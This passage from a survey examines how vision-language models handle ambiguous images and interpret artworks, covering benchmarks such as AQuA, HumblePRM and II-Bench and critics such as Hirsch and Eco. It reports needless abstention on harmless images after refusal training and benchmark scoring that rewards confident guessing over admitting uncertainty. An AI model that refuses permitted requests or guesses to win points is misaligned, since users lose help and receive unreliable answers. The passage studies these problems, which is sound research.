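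Some datasets now label this kind of ambiguity. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (2025) has 5,500 examples and marks every region each question could refer to. *MUCAR* includes ambiguous images paired with ambiguous text, chosen so that only one reading fits both. The 19 models tested on it did substantially worse than people.

*AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tests whether models choose the right form of answer to questions about everyday photographs, which it sorts into four levels. A model should answer directly at the first two levels, where the question is clear or a vague word like "this" has one obvious target. It should list the answers when there are two or three plausible targets, and ask for clarification when there are many. People largely shared these preferences at the two easier levels, agreeing in 98 of 100 cases. At the two harder levels they agreed in only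 64 of 100, partly because some would list three or four candidates where others would ask.

GPT-5's answers were consistent with the photograph 98.4% of the time, but it gave a list in only 0.33% of the cases that called for one and asked a question in only 0.78% of the cases that called for one. Testing only for hallucination would have revealed very little wrong with these answers. Explicit instructions about the four options raised the rates of listing and asking to 10.7% and 4.8%.

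Training had a much larger effect. Jang and Kim trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, first on example answers and then with rewards. An answer of the right kind scored 1 point, or 0.7 if it contained a factual error, while a true answer of the wrong kind scored nothing. The trained model listed options in 82% of the cases that called for it and asked for clarification in 86% of the cases that called for that. Its rate of factually consistent answers barely changed, from 79.9% to 81.1%. In a follow-up on 100 of the most ambiguous questions, it answered 80 correctly after receiving one clarifying hint, so asking usually helps, but one time in five the user would take an extra turn and still get a wrong answer.

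### When one reading is dangerous

Suppose a user sends a photograph of unlabelled capsules and asks how to store them. They could be vitamins or an illegal drug. Listing the possibilities wouldn't tell the user how to store the capsules, because the instructions depend on what they are.

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *HumblePRM*, trained models to decline when an image is ambiguous. They call an image ambiguous if it supports at least two plausible interpretations that call for different responses, one of them is unsafe, and no visible detail shows which is correct. The ambiguity has to remain when the user's request is removed, so a question that could refer to either of two mugs wouldn't qualify.

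They found no large dataset of this kind, so they generated one. They wrote templates for ten types of scene, including unknown substances, violence that might be sport, and electronics that might be a hobby project or a bomb, and filled in the details with randomly chosen subjects, lighting and camera angles. They alternated among three image generators so that a model couldn't learn to spot ambiguous images by one generator's style. They then used language models to write requests for practical instructions. Answering these requests confidently would be harmful if the dangerous reading of the image were true.

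The training method relies on a process reward model, which scores each step of another model's reasoning. Here the steps were a description of the image, a judgement of whether the description was enough to act on, and a response. The reward model learned from 3,000 examples with a separate label on each step. In some examples, the description was false but the reasoning from it was sensible, while in others an accurate description led to an unjustifiably confident conclusion. Reddy and colleagues used the reward model to train two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E4B. For comparison, they trained the same models with an outcome reward model, which had learned from the same examples with only the final step labelled.

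| Model and training | Declined because of ambiguity | Accuracy on clear images | Needless abstention on clear, safe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 48.7% | 47.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, outcome reward | 48.3% | 54.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen, step rewards | 61.6% | 54.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemma, before training | 59.0% | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, outcome reward | 55.4% | 62.6% | 1.3% |
| Gemma, step rewards | 63.6% | 63.2% | 1.8% |

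The first column counts only refusals given *because* the image was unclear. A confident refusal counted as a mistake, just like confident advice, so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. The last column comes from a separate scoring with different categories, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

Rewarding the steps helped on ambiguous images, but rewarding only the outcome did not. Both kinds of reward improved accuracy on clear images by similar amounts. After training, Qwen also abstained unnecessarily more often, on about one in 20 clear, harmless images, up from about one in 400. That much caution may be reasonable for advice about unknown pills, but it would be annoying in a general assistant.

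No humans checked the labels. Three leading models chose the ambiguous test images by unanimous vote, and one of them, GPT-5.4, also graded the answers. The grading had categories for confident answers, refusals and declining because of ambiguity, but none for a conditional answer such as "if the label on the bottle says vitamin C, keep them cool and dry", which might serve the user better than declining.

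The results also provide little evidence about art or drawings. The duck-rabbit isn't ambiguous by this definition, because neither animal is dangerous. A model that declined to interpret it, or *Primavera*, would withhold valid readings without protecting anyone. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether their training makes models more reluctant to interpret such pictures.

### Scoring answers with a confidence target

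Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or "I don't know". Guessing can then only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found this kind of scoring in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed. They argue that it rewards hallucination, and they propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

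*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the target. With a target of 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, which is a slip; the summary in UNU's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts*, from the United Nations University, has the correct 3.)

Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal at dusk that is 60% likely to be a dog and 40% likely to be a fox. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3 and "I don't know" scores 0, answering "a dog" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should say "I don't know". That is sensible if a mistake has serious consequences, but "a dog or a fox" would be more helpful, and the rule has no score for that answer.

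The same rule can be applied to the duck-rabbit. Suppose the test writer entered only one animal as the correct answer, and there is a 60% chance that it was the duck. The arithmetic is the same, but the 60% now describes which answer test writers tend to choose. There is no uncertainty about the drawing, and a model could truthfully name both animals.

| Answer | Expected score if the key has one animal | Score if the key has both |
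|---|---|---|
| "A duck" | −0.6 | 1 |
| "A rabbit" | −1.4 | 1 |
| "You can see it as either" | 1 or −3 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

If the answer key lists only one animal, the best answer, which names more than one, earns 1 point if the grader accepts any answer that includes the expected animal and loses 3 if the grader allows only one animal. A model that can't predict how the grader will score its answer may score higher by saying "I don't know", even about a drawing it could describe perfectly.

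Putting both animals on the answer key removes the penalty, but then "a duck" scores as well as the complete answer. A test could instead give one point for each valid reading and subtract three for each invalid one. That would suit the duck-rabbit, where naming both animals would earn 2. For the animal at dusk, naming both would earn 1 − 3 = −2, even if the model had said only that it was one or the other. The test writer therefore has to decide beforehand whether the image has two correct answers or one that nobody can make out.

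Kalai and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their definition of an error doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on context outside the prompt, and they note that models can also express uncertainty by hedging, omitting details or asking questions. The rule doesn't specify a score for "probably a dog", and labelling rules for hallucination also differ on how to treat such hedges. Paintings are even harder to score because nobody can write a complete answer key for *Primavera*, so a model that offered a good reading missing from the key would lose three points.

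## Can an interpretation of an artwork be wrong, and how well do models interpret art?

Nobody can write a complete list of the correct readings of *Primavera*, but a checker may only need to recognise the bad ones. Critics have argued for decades about whether anyone can do that, mostly over poems and novels, and three of their positions also apply to pictures. On one view, whether a reading is correct depends on the artist's intention. On another, it depends on the work and the conventions its public shares. The most permissive view accepts many readings and rejects only those that are incompatible with the work.

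### The artist's intention

In *The Aims of Interpretation*, the literary critic E. D. Hirsch separates a text's meaning from its significance. He defines meaning as "what the author meant by his use of a particular sign sequence" (quoted in Leschert, 1992), and in his view it doesn't change. Significance is a relationship between that meaning and something else, such as a later reader, another era or a different set of values, so it can change with every reader.

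Suppose the photographer of the kitchen arranged the glasses and the suitcase to show a homecoming, and said so in an interview. By Hirsch's standard, "the picture is about separation" is a false statement of its meaning, although "it reminds me of my own separation" is a good statement of its significance. On this view, a model hallucinates if it gives the picture a meaning that its maker never intended. But a model that sees only the picture can't know about the interview, so it could choose the reading that the visible evidence best supports and still be wrong.

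Hirsch argues mainly that without a stable meaning, interpreters would have nothing to be right or wrong about. He recalls a theorist who denied that correct interpretation was possible and then said Hirsch had misinterpreted him. Hirsch concedes that nobody can be absolutely certain of having recovered an author's meaning, and that nothing in a text forces readers to look for it, since they can construct several meanings from the same words. He calls seeking the author's meaning an ethical choice, though he thinks it is the only practical one for a discipline that aims at knowledge.

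His notion of intention is also narrower than it sounds. In a note to *Objective Interpretation* (1960), he agrees with his opponents that private associations aren't part of a text's meaning, which includes only what other people could understand under the shared norms of the language. If the same applies to pictures, a divorce wouldn't become part of the kitchen photograph's meaning just because the photographer was thinking about it.

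### The work and its public

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1954), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, reject the author's intention as a standard for judging a literary work, and they ask how a critic would discover it. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows what the poet was trying to do; if not, the critic has to look outside the poem for an intention that never took effect in it. They conclude that a poem belongs to the public because it is made of language, which also belongs to the public.

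They therefore sort evidence by where it comes from. Internal evidence includes the words, the grammar, and everything in the language and culture that gives the words their sense. External evidence is private, such as a diary or a letter about why the poet wrote the poem. The special meanings that an author or a circle of friends attached to certain words fall between the two, and critics may use them in moderation.

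Wimsatt and Beardsley's main example is a poem by John Donne in which a man asks his lover to part from him calmly. Donne writes that "moving of th'earth" brings harm and fear. One critic took this as a reference to the new astronomy, in which the earth goes round the sun, and Donne's letters and sermons show an interest in that theory. Wimsatt and Beardsley reply that the words fit an earthquake much better, because the earth's orbit is smooth and never stops, whereas Donne describes people working out afterwards what the movement did and meant. They accept that Donne was interested in the new astronomy, but think this knowledge led the critic to a worse reading.

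Models could easily make this kind of mistake because they can draw on so much biographical information about famous artists. A model that recognises a Van Gogh can connect almost anything in it to his illness. By Wimsatt and Beardsley's standard, that interpretation would need support from the painting itself or from shared conventions, even if every biographical detail were correct. Those conventions would presumably include established symbols such as Panofsky's lilies. In the kitchen example, Wimsatt and Beardsley would disregard the interview. If the overturned glass and suitcase express separation better than a homecoming, then separation is the better reading, and the photographer didn't quite make the picture they wanted.

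In *The Affective Fallacy*, the same two critics object to confusing a poem with its effects on people. Their objection is relevant when models say, as they constantly do, that a painting "evokes" some feeling. Unlike "the figures in this painting are calm," "this painting makes viewers calm" is a claim about viewers rather than the painting, so looking harder at the canvas won't settle it.

### What the work rules out

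The Italian novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco (1990), in *Interpretation and Overinterpretation*, looks for a position between these critics and those who let readers interpret a text however they like. He thinks an author's intention is hard to discover and often irrelevant. But if Jack the Ripper had claimed to be acting on his interpretation of Saint Luke's Gospel, nearly everyone would call it a bad interpretation. One such case is enough to show that interpretation has some public criteria. Eco concludes that there is a rule for identifying bad readings, even if there may be none for finding the best one.

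Eco takes the rule from Augustine. A reading of one part of a text is acceptable if the rest confirms it, and a reader must reject it if another part challenges it. Eco tested this with a game Borges suggested, reading the *Imitation of Christ*, a medieval devotional book, as if the modern novelist Céline had written it. A few sentences fitted surprisingly well, but most of the book did not.

Eco also says a detail should be treated as a clue only if it has no simpler explanation, points to one cause or a small class of causes, and fits the other evidence. A detective learns very little from a copy of the most popular morning paper at a crime scene, because it could have belonged to the victim or to a million other people, but a unique jewel known to belong to one person is a clue. This test is close to the likelihood ratio, since the newspaper is about equally likely to be there whoever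 committed the crime.

Gabriele Rossetti, a nineteenth-century critic, broke these conditions when he tried to show that Dante used a Masonic emblem made up of a rose, a cross and a pelican. All three appear in the *Divine Comedy*, but the rose and the cross never appear together, and each was already a common image that a Christian poet had ordinary reasons to use. A model would make the same mistake if it correctly identified a rose, a cross and a bird in a painting and concluded from them that the painting referred to a secret brotherhood.

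Eco's rule is hard to apply because it relies on a criterion of economy that he doesn't define. He admits that the method is circular, since readers guess what the whole work is about and then test the guess against the whole work. The rule also allows some weak readings. One critic heard "die" and "urn" in Wordsworth's word "diurnal", in a poem about a dead girl. Eco thinks nothing either proves or excludes this reading, so he calls it generous but not absurd. In the kitchen example, the readings of separation and homecoming would both pass. On Eco's view, a hallucination would be a reading that some part of the picture contradicts, or one based on details that have a more ordinary explanation.

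### Medea as a loving mother

All three positions agree on Delacroix's *Medea Furious*. In Greek myth, Medea kills her children to take revenge on their father. Delacroix shows her in a cave, holding the children and a dagger.

Padó and Thomas (2025), in *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*, showed this painting to three models without its title. One model described a nude woman seated on a rock with a child in her arms and another child "playfully interacting" with her, but didn't mention the dagger. It called the emotion positive and the scene a "tender and intimate moment", citing the way the woman held the child close, the soft lighting and her serene expression.

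The table of answers attributes this reading to Qwen-32B, the largest of the three models, while the text attributes a similar one to Qwen-7B. The wording differs, so both models may have made the mistake. According to the text, Qwen-7B mentioned a sword and some tension but still concluded that the picture was about motherly love.

An ordinary hallucination test would detect few errors here. The woman, the children and the rocks are all in the painting, and leaving out a dagger doesn't count as inventing an object. Some details, such as the playful child, are false, but the main fault is that the interpretation doesn't account for the dagger, which contradicts it. Padó and Thomas suggest that the model focused on the mother and children, who usually appear in affectionate scenes. They also think safety training may have made it less likely to describe violence, though they saw similar failures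 in other cases.

It would be unfair to blame a model for not naming Medea if it wasn't given the title. Someone who doesn't know the myth might reasonably suppose that the woman is defending her children against an attacker. That reading is wrong, but it accounts for the dagger. The three positions treat it differently, as the following verdicts on four possible readings show. These verdicts apply the critics' arguments to a painting that none of them discussed in the works above.

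| Reading of the painting | Hirsch | Wimsatt and Beardsley | Eco |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tender moment between mother and child | Wrong, because Delacroix painted Medea | Wrong, because the visible scene doesn't support it | Wrong, because the dagger contradicts it |
| A mother defending her children | Wrong for the same reason | Reasonable without the title, wrong if the title is part of the work | Acceptable without the title, excluded with it |
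| Fury that has overcome a mother's love | Right if Delacroix meant it | Supported by the scene and the myth | Acceptable |
| Delacroix's anger after a family quarrel | A private association, even if there was a quarrel | Depends on private evidence | No clue in the picture points to it |

A checker can therefore reject the tender reading without deciding which theory is right. The defending-mother reading is harder to judge because the verdict depends on whether the prompt includes the title. If it does, a model that ignores the title has made a mistake. If it doesn't, the fairest criticism of a model that gives this reading is that it should have hedged with a word like "perhaps".

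### How the models did on 38 artworks

Padó, a computational linguist, and Thomas, an art historian, wanted to know whether models could help with research on emotion in large image archives. They chose pairs of similar images, mostly paintings, from the Middle Ages to the twentieth century, and covered up writing that might have provided clues. Besides the two Qwen models, they tested LLaVA-Llama-8B. All three are small models that anyone can download.

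Each model answered eight questions about each work. The questions covered, in order, what kind of object it was, what it showed, whether it involved an emotion and which one, how the artist expressed the emotion, whether there was a symbol for it, and how intense it was. The paper reports a total of 960 answers, which would require 40 images, but it lists only 38, which would give 912 answers (38 images × 8 questions × 3 models).

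The two researchers judged the answers themselves and reported a consensus. They gave no percentages and didn't say how often they initially agreed, so their findings describe patterns and can't be turned into an error rate. All but one of the works come from the Western canon.

The models did well on the basic questions. They nearly always identified the type of artwork and mostly described its content accurately. They were often right about emotions too, especially when faces and postures made them obvious. One model, describing Caspar David Friedrich's *Morning on the Riesengebirge*, connected the gradation from warm yellow to cool blue with a feeling of depth, and the empty landscape with loneliness. Padó and Thomas found almost nothing to add to this description as art history.

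The models had the most trouble with symbols. They recognised some common ones, such as a skull for mortality, but they almost always answered yes when asked whether a work used a symbol. They then had to name one, so they also called facial expressions, colours and shadows symbols. Only Qwen-32B sometimes said that there was no symbol. Part of the problem is therefore how models respond to yes/no questions, and they might invent fewer symbols if asked an open question such as "what, if anything, is symbolic here?"

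In Dürer's engraving *Melencolia I*, a winged woman who personifies melancholy sits among tools and other objects. LLaVA-Llama gave her a halo that isn't there and explained it as a sign of holiness. A halo does conventionally mean holiness, so the interpretation follows correctly from a false description. Padó and Thomas think the engraving's resemblance to religious pictures may have suggested the halo. In the Medea case, the model made the opposite error by overlooking a real dagger, an omission that a checker looking only for invented objects would miss.

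Greater knowledge of art didn't always help the models. Qwen-32B mistook Seurat's *Circus Sideshow* for his more famous *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, and its description mixed details from the picture with information about the more famous painting. The smaller LLaVA-Llama had less knowledge of artists and styles but was better at recognising symbols.

Some of the models' readings were too general to be wrong. All three used "contemplation" or a related word for more than half the images. In Eco's example, "Achilles is a lion" works as a metaphor because few others are as fierce, but "Achilles is a duck" fails if it rests only on both having two legs, as so many things do. Similarly, most quiet paintings could be called contemplative, so that answer will pass nearly any test for hallucination but give a user almost no information about the particular painting.

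Other verdicts depend on the judges' own view of interpretation. Padó and Thomas doubted that a cypress in a Böcklin painting symbolized timelessness, because they didn't consider this an established convention. Wimsatt and Beardsley would probably also have asked whether the convention was established. Eco's rule would allow the reading unless something in the picture contradicted it.

Similarly, the models found both positive and negative emotions in near-abstract works by Turner, Whistler and Rothko, sometimes adding that it depended on the viewer. Padó and Thomas called this inconsistent, but a painting with few recognisable objects contains little that could contradict either reading, so naming both could be the best answer. Qwen-7B's answers about Corot's *The Blast*, which shows a small figure and trees bent by a storm, are harder to defend. The model called the scene tranquil and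 mentioned a "gentle breeze", then said in its next answer that the storm evoked fear.

The researchers asked each question separately, so a model could not check a new answer against its earlier ones. This probably made contradictions more common than they would be in a conversation. When asked about symbols in Medea, Qwen-32B said that the child seemed to be in distress and that the woman looked sombre. It had evidently detected some of the evidence against its interpretation of the scene as tender, but nothing in the procedure made it compare the two.

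### Asking for visible evidence

One possible remedy is to have a model describe the picture carefully before judging it. Jiang and Chen (2025) tried something like this in *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot*, and they count "unsubstantiated artistic interpretations" as hallucinations. They studied judgments of quality, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well models interpret an artwork's meaning.

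The study used a dataset called FineArtBench, which contains 1,000 pictures to use as content and 1,000 descriptions of styles. Ten image-editing programs redrew pictures in requested styles. For example, they redrew a photograph of people on a bench in the style of Caravaggio. Eighteen people with a general knowledge of fine art then compared two versions at a time and chose the better one. They couldn't skip a pair or declare a tie, and they made about 80,000 choices in all.

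Jiang and Chen turned these choices into rankings. One of their two methods, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each image *i* a hidden quality score *Q*ᵢ and assumes that

probability of preferring *i* to *j* = *Q*ᵢ / (*Q*ᵢ + *Q*ⱼ)

If one image has a score of 3 and another has a score of 1, people should prefer the first 75% of the time. The method finds the scores that best fit the observed choices. Averaging the scores across tasks gives a ranking of the ten programs.

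They then had three models make the same comparisons under different instructions. In the simplest version, a model only named the winner. In another, it reasoned "step by step" before answering, a common way to improve results in mathematics and logic. In their own method, ArtCoT, the model first compares how well each image matches the style and preserves the original content. It then takes the role of an art critic, looks again, and says whether it agrees with its first analysis. As the critic, it has to identify which visual features are essential to the style and judge whether the content has survived and whether there are distortions or clashing colours. In response to a final prompt, it names the winner.

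The results below use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a model's ranking matches the experts' exactly and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Model | What it ranked | Winner only | Step by step | ArtCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Programs | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | Images within a task | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Programs | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Images within a task | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
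| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Programs | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Images within a task | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

ArtCoT gave the best result in every row. Across both ranking methods, step-by-step reasoning lowered the correlation in nine of twelve comparisons and raised it slightly in the other three. Two models with built-in reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also did poorly, with correlations below 0.3. So for these models, more reasoning usually didn't help unless the instructions specified what to reason about.

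In the Caravaggio example, Gemini with step-by-step reasoning preferred the version that the experts had rejected, because of its "Caravaggio-esque atmosphere". Under ArtCoT, the critic listed features of Caravaggio's work, such as strong contrasts of light and dark, and criticized a bright blob in the background of one version. Another person could check for the blob more easily than for the atmosphere.

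The models seem to have used the images, because the correlation for images within a task fell from 0.61 to 0.29 when Jiang and Chen reduced the resolution to a quarter. Removing the critic stage worsened the results more than removing the first analysis. That fits the Medea case, in which the model gave visible evidence for its answer but never reconsidered it.

### Did ArtCoT reduce unsupported interpretation?

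Jiang and Chen also asked people to read the models' reasoning and rate the severity of four kinds of hallucination: factual errors about what was visible, factual errors about the style, opinionated wording, and unsupported interpretation. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with the step-by-step result before each arrow and the ArtCoT result after it.

| Model | Visual errors | Errors about style | Opinionated wording | Unsupported interpretation |
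|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.33 → 0.18 |
| Claude | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.22 → 0.13 | 0.58 → 0.22 | 0.48 → 0.31 |
| Gemini | 0.31 → 0.28 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.59 → 0.22 |

Unsupported interpretation fell for every model, most for Gemini, while visual errors hardly changed. Jiang and Chen infer that the models' visual perception was adequate and that the problem was their reasoning. They say models tend to "feel" instead of reasoning, and that evidence-based prompts suppress this tendency.

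A simpler explanation for much of the drop is that the ArtCoT prompts cover style, preservation of content and visible defects, but not what a picture means, so a model that follows them has less occasion to interpret anything. We can't tell from the scores whether its remaining interpretations were better supported or it just offered fewer, because nobody counted the supported ones. A prompt that forbade interpretation would presumably bring the score close to zero.

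The raters also saw only cases in which the model had disagreed with the human choice. They didn't know which model or prompt had produced each text, but they were reading arguments against their own judgements and might have found them less convincing for that reason. ArtCoT agreed with people more often, so its remaining disagreements may have involved different and harder pairs. Because nobody rated the cases of agreement, we can't tell whether unsupported interpretation was more common when the models chose wrongly than when they chose correctly.

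The human rankings are more consistent than people's actual opinions. Jiang and Chen removed about a third of the judgements, 20.1% because people were split nearly evenly and another 15.3% because preferences were circular (A beat B, B beat C and C beat A). This raised their measure of how well a single ranking fitted the judgements from 0.17, below their own threshold of 0.2 for a good fit, to 0.31. Filtering is reasonable for a study of whether models can match a consensus, but it removes the cases in which several answers might be defensible, and those matter most for interpretation.

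The study also describes hedges such as "appears" and "seemingly" as signs of weak reasoning, and it measured subjective language partly by counting such words. By that measure, "the couple appears to be parting" is worse than "the couple is parting", although the first is more accurate if the picture leaves the matter open. With ArtCoT, the share of subjective words fell from 17–21% to 5–7%. But ArtCoT's answers were also much longer, with Gemini's growing from 123 words to 740 on average, so an answer could contain as many hedges as before and still score better.

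Jiang and Chen have some grounds for distrusting hedges, though. Padó and Thomas found that their models hedged unreliably, weakening claims that were certain and stating uncertain ones flatly. Hedges are useful only if a model adds them more often when it is likely to be wrong. Counting hedging words can't measure that, and a model trained to lower the count would learn to drop helpful hedges along with empty ones.

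Some of this is also probably not hallucination. When a model writes that an image's colours "feel jarring", it is judging the image, not making up a fact about it or giving it a meaning. Hirsch insisted that understanding a work is separate from criticising it and comes first, so a model can judge colour poorly and still understand a painting correctly.

There is still good evidence that prompts directing these three models to specific visible features brought their rankings of redrawn pictures closer to people's rankings. There is much less evidence that the same prompts would improve a reading of *Medea*. Jiang and Chen say ArtCoT may not suit conceptual art, whose value depends heavily on interpretation.

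Asking for supporting evidence wouldn't have been enough for *Medea*. When Padó and Thomas asked whether the emotion was positive or negative, they also asked for a brief justification, and the model supplied one. Eco's rule suggests asking instead for visible details that fit the proposed reading badly. A model that looked for such details in *Medea* might have found the dagger. The critic stage of ArtCoT comes close to this by asking the model whether it agrees with its earlier analysis, but its questions concern style and defects, not details that contradict a meaning.

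### Evidence from outside the picture, and newer models

Visible evidence also can't establish a convention, such as the meaning of Panofsky's lilies. *A-MAR* (2026) points out that symbolic meaning and historical context often can't be observed directly in an image, and argues that existing systems for understanding art tie their reasoning only weakly to evidence. One remedy would be to give a source for each step of an explanation. A checker could then accept "there are lilies" based on the picture and "lilies stand for chastity" based on a reference book, rather than calling the second claim a hallucination.

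*MIRAGE* (2026), a system for interpreting artworks with several figures, first collects evidence about how the figures relate to each other and only then generates an interpretation. It is unrelated to the similarly named study of missing images. This approach seems well suited to a painting such as *Medea*, where the model got the relationship between the mother and the children wrong, but it would still depend on the first stage detecting the dagger.

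Neither approach guarantees that a model's answer came from the evidence it cites. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) examines this more directly for artistic style. It extracts visual concepts that models use internally and shows art historians 24 image patches for each one. The historians say what the patches have in common and whether they form a coherent idea. In a separate test, they judge which concepts are relevant to a work's style without knowing which ones the model relied on. Style is easier to study than meaning because brushwork and composition are visible.

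Established symbols are probably the easiest kind of content for a model to interpret. Painters gave many saints standard attributes so that viewers could recognise them. *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models in Zero-shot and Few-shot Scenarios* (2025) found that general-purpose models could identify saints such as George and Sebastian in Christian art without special training. But each test image had one correct label from a fairly short list, and giving the models examples didn't consistently help.

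Partial credit would make such tests more informative. *Automatic Iconographic Annotation of Medieval Illuminations* (2026) proposes scoring labels by how close they are to the correct one in a hierarchy of subjects, so that a nearly correct label loses less credit than an unrelated one. Confusing one martyr with another could then lose less credit than calling a martyr a merchant, whereas most hallucination labels would count both as wrong.

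Recent commercial models can also describe what is visible in a painting without identifying its subject. *CANVAS* (2026) collected about 50 descriptions of famous paintings from each of three models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only seven descriptions in total showed that the model had recognised the particular work, for instance by naming it or its figures. Four came from Gemini, two from GPT-5 Mini and one from Claude, a difference that could be due to chance. For Leonardo's *Last Supper*, Gemini mentioned Christ and his disciples, while GPT-5 Mini described "a calm, robed figure in red" at a crowded table, with companions who lean, point and whisper.

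GPT-5 Mini's description contains nothing that a hallucination checker would flag, but someone who couldn't see the painting might not learn that it shows the Last Supper. The model may well have recognised such a famous work but described only its visible features because of how it interpreted the task, so this is weak evidence about its ability to recognise the painting. These are also small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones were available by late 2026.

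A model that knows an artwork's subject may still misinterpret it when the artist means the opposite of what the picture seems to celebrate. In *Pioneers*, the Romanian artist Ciprian Mureşan portrayed communist youth as rebels and villains to mock the propaganda of the 1980s. *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026) had Gemini and ChatGPT make pastiches of the work, and both produced ordinary patriotic drummers. The test doesn't settle whether either model understood the satire, because an image generator can fail to draw irony that the model would have recognised in words.

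## When is the literal description the mistaken one?

In satire such as Mureşan's, a viewer can identify every object correctly and still miss the point. The same is true of visual metaphor, which presents one thing as if it were another. *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (Mago, Mettes and Rudinac, 2025), a survey of how machines recognise abstract concepts, mentions an image that merges a cheetah with a racing car. Linguists call the subject of such a comparison the tenor and the thing it resembles the vehicle. Here the car is presumably the tenor and the cheetah the vehicle, and the quality they share is speed.

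"A big cat with wheels" would be an accurate caption for this image and a good answer to "What is in the picture?" It would be a poor answer to "What is the point of the picture?", but it still wouldn't contain a hallucination.

### A princess, a frog and three answers

*Let Androids Dream* (Zhang and Niu, 2025) compares three answers to a question about a comic in which a princess accepts a frog. To get the joke, a reader has to combine the drawing with a story that the comic doesn't show.

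| In the comic | What the reader already knows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A princess and a frog | The fairy tale in which the frog becomes a prince | The reader expects a transformation |
| A heart | Hearts stand for love | The condition for the transformation seems to be met |
| A humorous twist | How the fairy tale ends | The expectation fails |

According to the answer key, the point is that fairy tales don't always carry over to reality. "A princess accepts a frog, and there is a heart" would be accurate, but it leaves out the expectation that the joke depends on.

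When asked to answer directly from six options, the model chose "love is not all-powerful", which Zhang and Niu call superficial. When asked to reason step by step, it chose the option that princesses can transform frogs. They call this over-inference, because the model applied the familiar story to a comic that departs from it. With their method, the model chose the expected answer.

The second answer is clearly wrong because the twist contradicts it. The first, "Love is not all-powerful," is harder to dismiss because it is a moral rather than a description of the scene, and the comic supports it fairly well if the princess's love doesn't change the frog. Someone who gave that answer might have fully understood the joke.

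### Multiple choice

The comic comes from a type of test that researchers call image implication. For *II-Bench* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), 50 undergraduates collected and labeled illustrations, memes, comics, posters and other pictures. The final set has 1,222 of the original 20,150 images and 1,434 questions, each with six options and one correct answer. At least three annotators checked each question, and the team settled disagreements by consensus. *Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a Chinese counterpart, CII-Bench, with 698 images and 800 questions. At least five annotators checked each question.

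Consensus produces a usable answer key but removes the record of disagreement, so a question everyone agreed on at once looks the same as one they had to argue over. One II-Bench example asks what a glowing eye signifies. The correct option is the unending watchfulness of authority, while the wrong ones include surveillance in society and the omnipresent gaze of social norms. Choosing surveillance would score zero, the same as choosing the pursuit of knowledge.

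People averaged 90.3% on II-Bench, so most of its questions probably have a clear enough answer. This is less certain for CII-Bench, where three Chinese PhD students averaged 78.2% overall and 65.9% on traditional culture, with a top score of only 66.7% in that category. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the specialised knowledge such questions require, but some of the "mistakes" could also be reasonable readings missing from the answer key. All three students choosing the same wrong option would suggest a fault in the key, whereas scattered choices would suggest guessing.

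The wording of the options also gives clues to the correct answer. A text-only model that never saw the pictures scored 32.5% on CII-Bench, about twice the score expected from random guessing.

Both teams discarded images without a metaphorical meaning. That makes sense for a test of metaphor, but it means the tests don't penalize a model for finding hidden meaning in everything. They would not have detected this fault in the models that called nearly every facial expression in a painting a symbol.

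### True or false

In *MetaphorStar*, Zhang, Niu and Li (2026) converted II-Bench into true-false statements. They gave GPT-4.1 a written description of each image and its agreed meaning, and had it generate about ten statements for each image, some on the meaning and some on plain visual facts. After checking the statements by hand, they had 14,099, which they divided into a training set and a test called TFQ-Bench.

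This format could accept more than one reading of a picture, because several statements can be true of it. But GPT-4.1 worked from a single agreed meaning and also had to write plausible false statements, so a second valid reading could easily have become one of the false ones. Disagreement would then be harder to see than in multiple choice, because a reader can't tell which reading the test writer preferred.

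The scores also need some decoding. On the short version of the test, which has 492 statements about 50 images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 58% and several models scored below 40%, although coin-flipping gets half of all true-false statements right. Every score is an even number, however, which is what would happen if a model earned credit for an image only by judging all of its statements correctly. With ten statements per image and independent errors, a model that is right about 95% of individual statements would get

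0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60% of the images. If this is how the scoring worked, a score of 28% corresponds to about 88% of individual statements, so these models understood much more than the scores suggest.

### Free explanation

In the third format, the model explains the image in its own words. Zhang and Niu had GPT-4o score these explanations from 1 to 5 by comparing each with one human-written explanation. An answer must be highly consistent with that reference to get a 5, so a good reading that differs from it will probably lose points.

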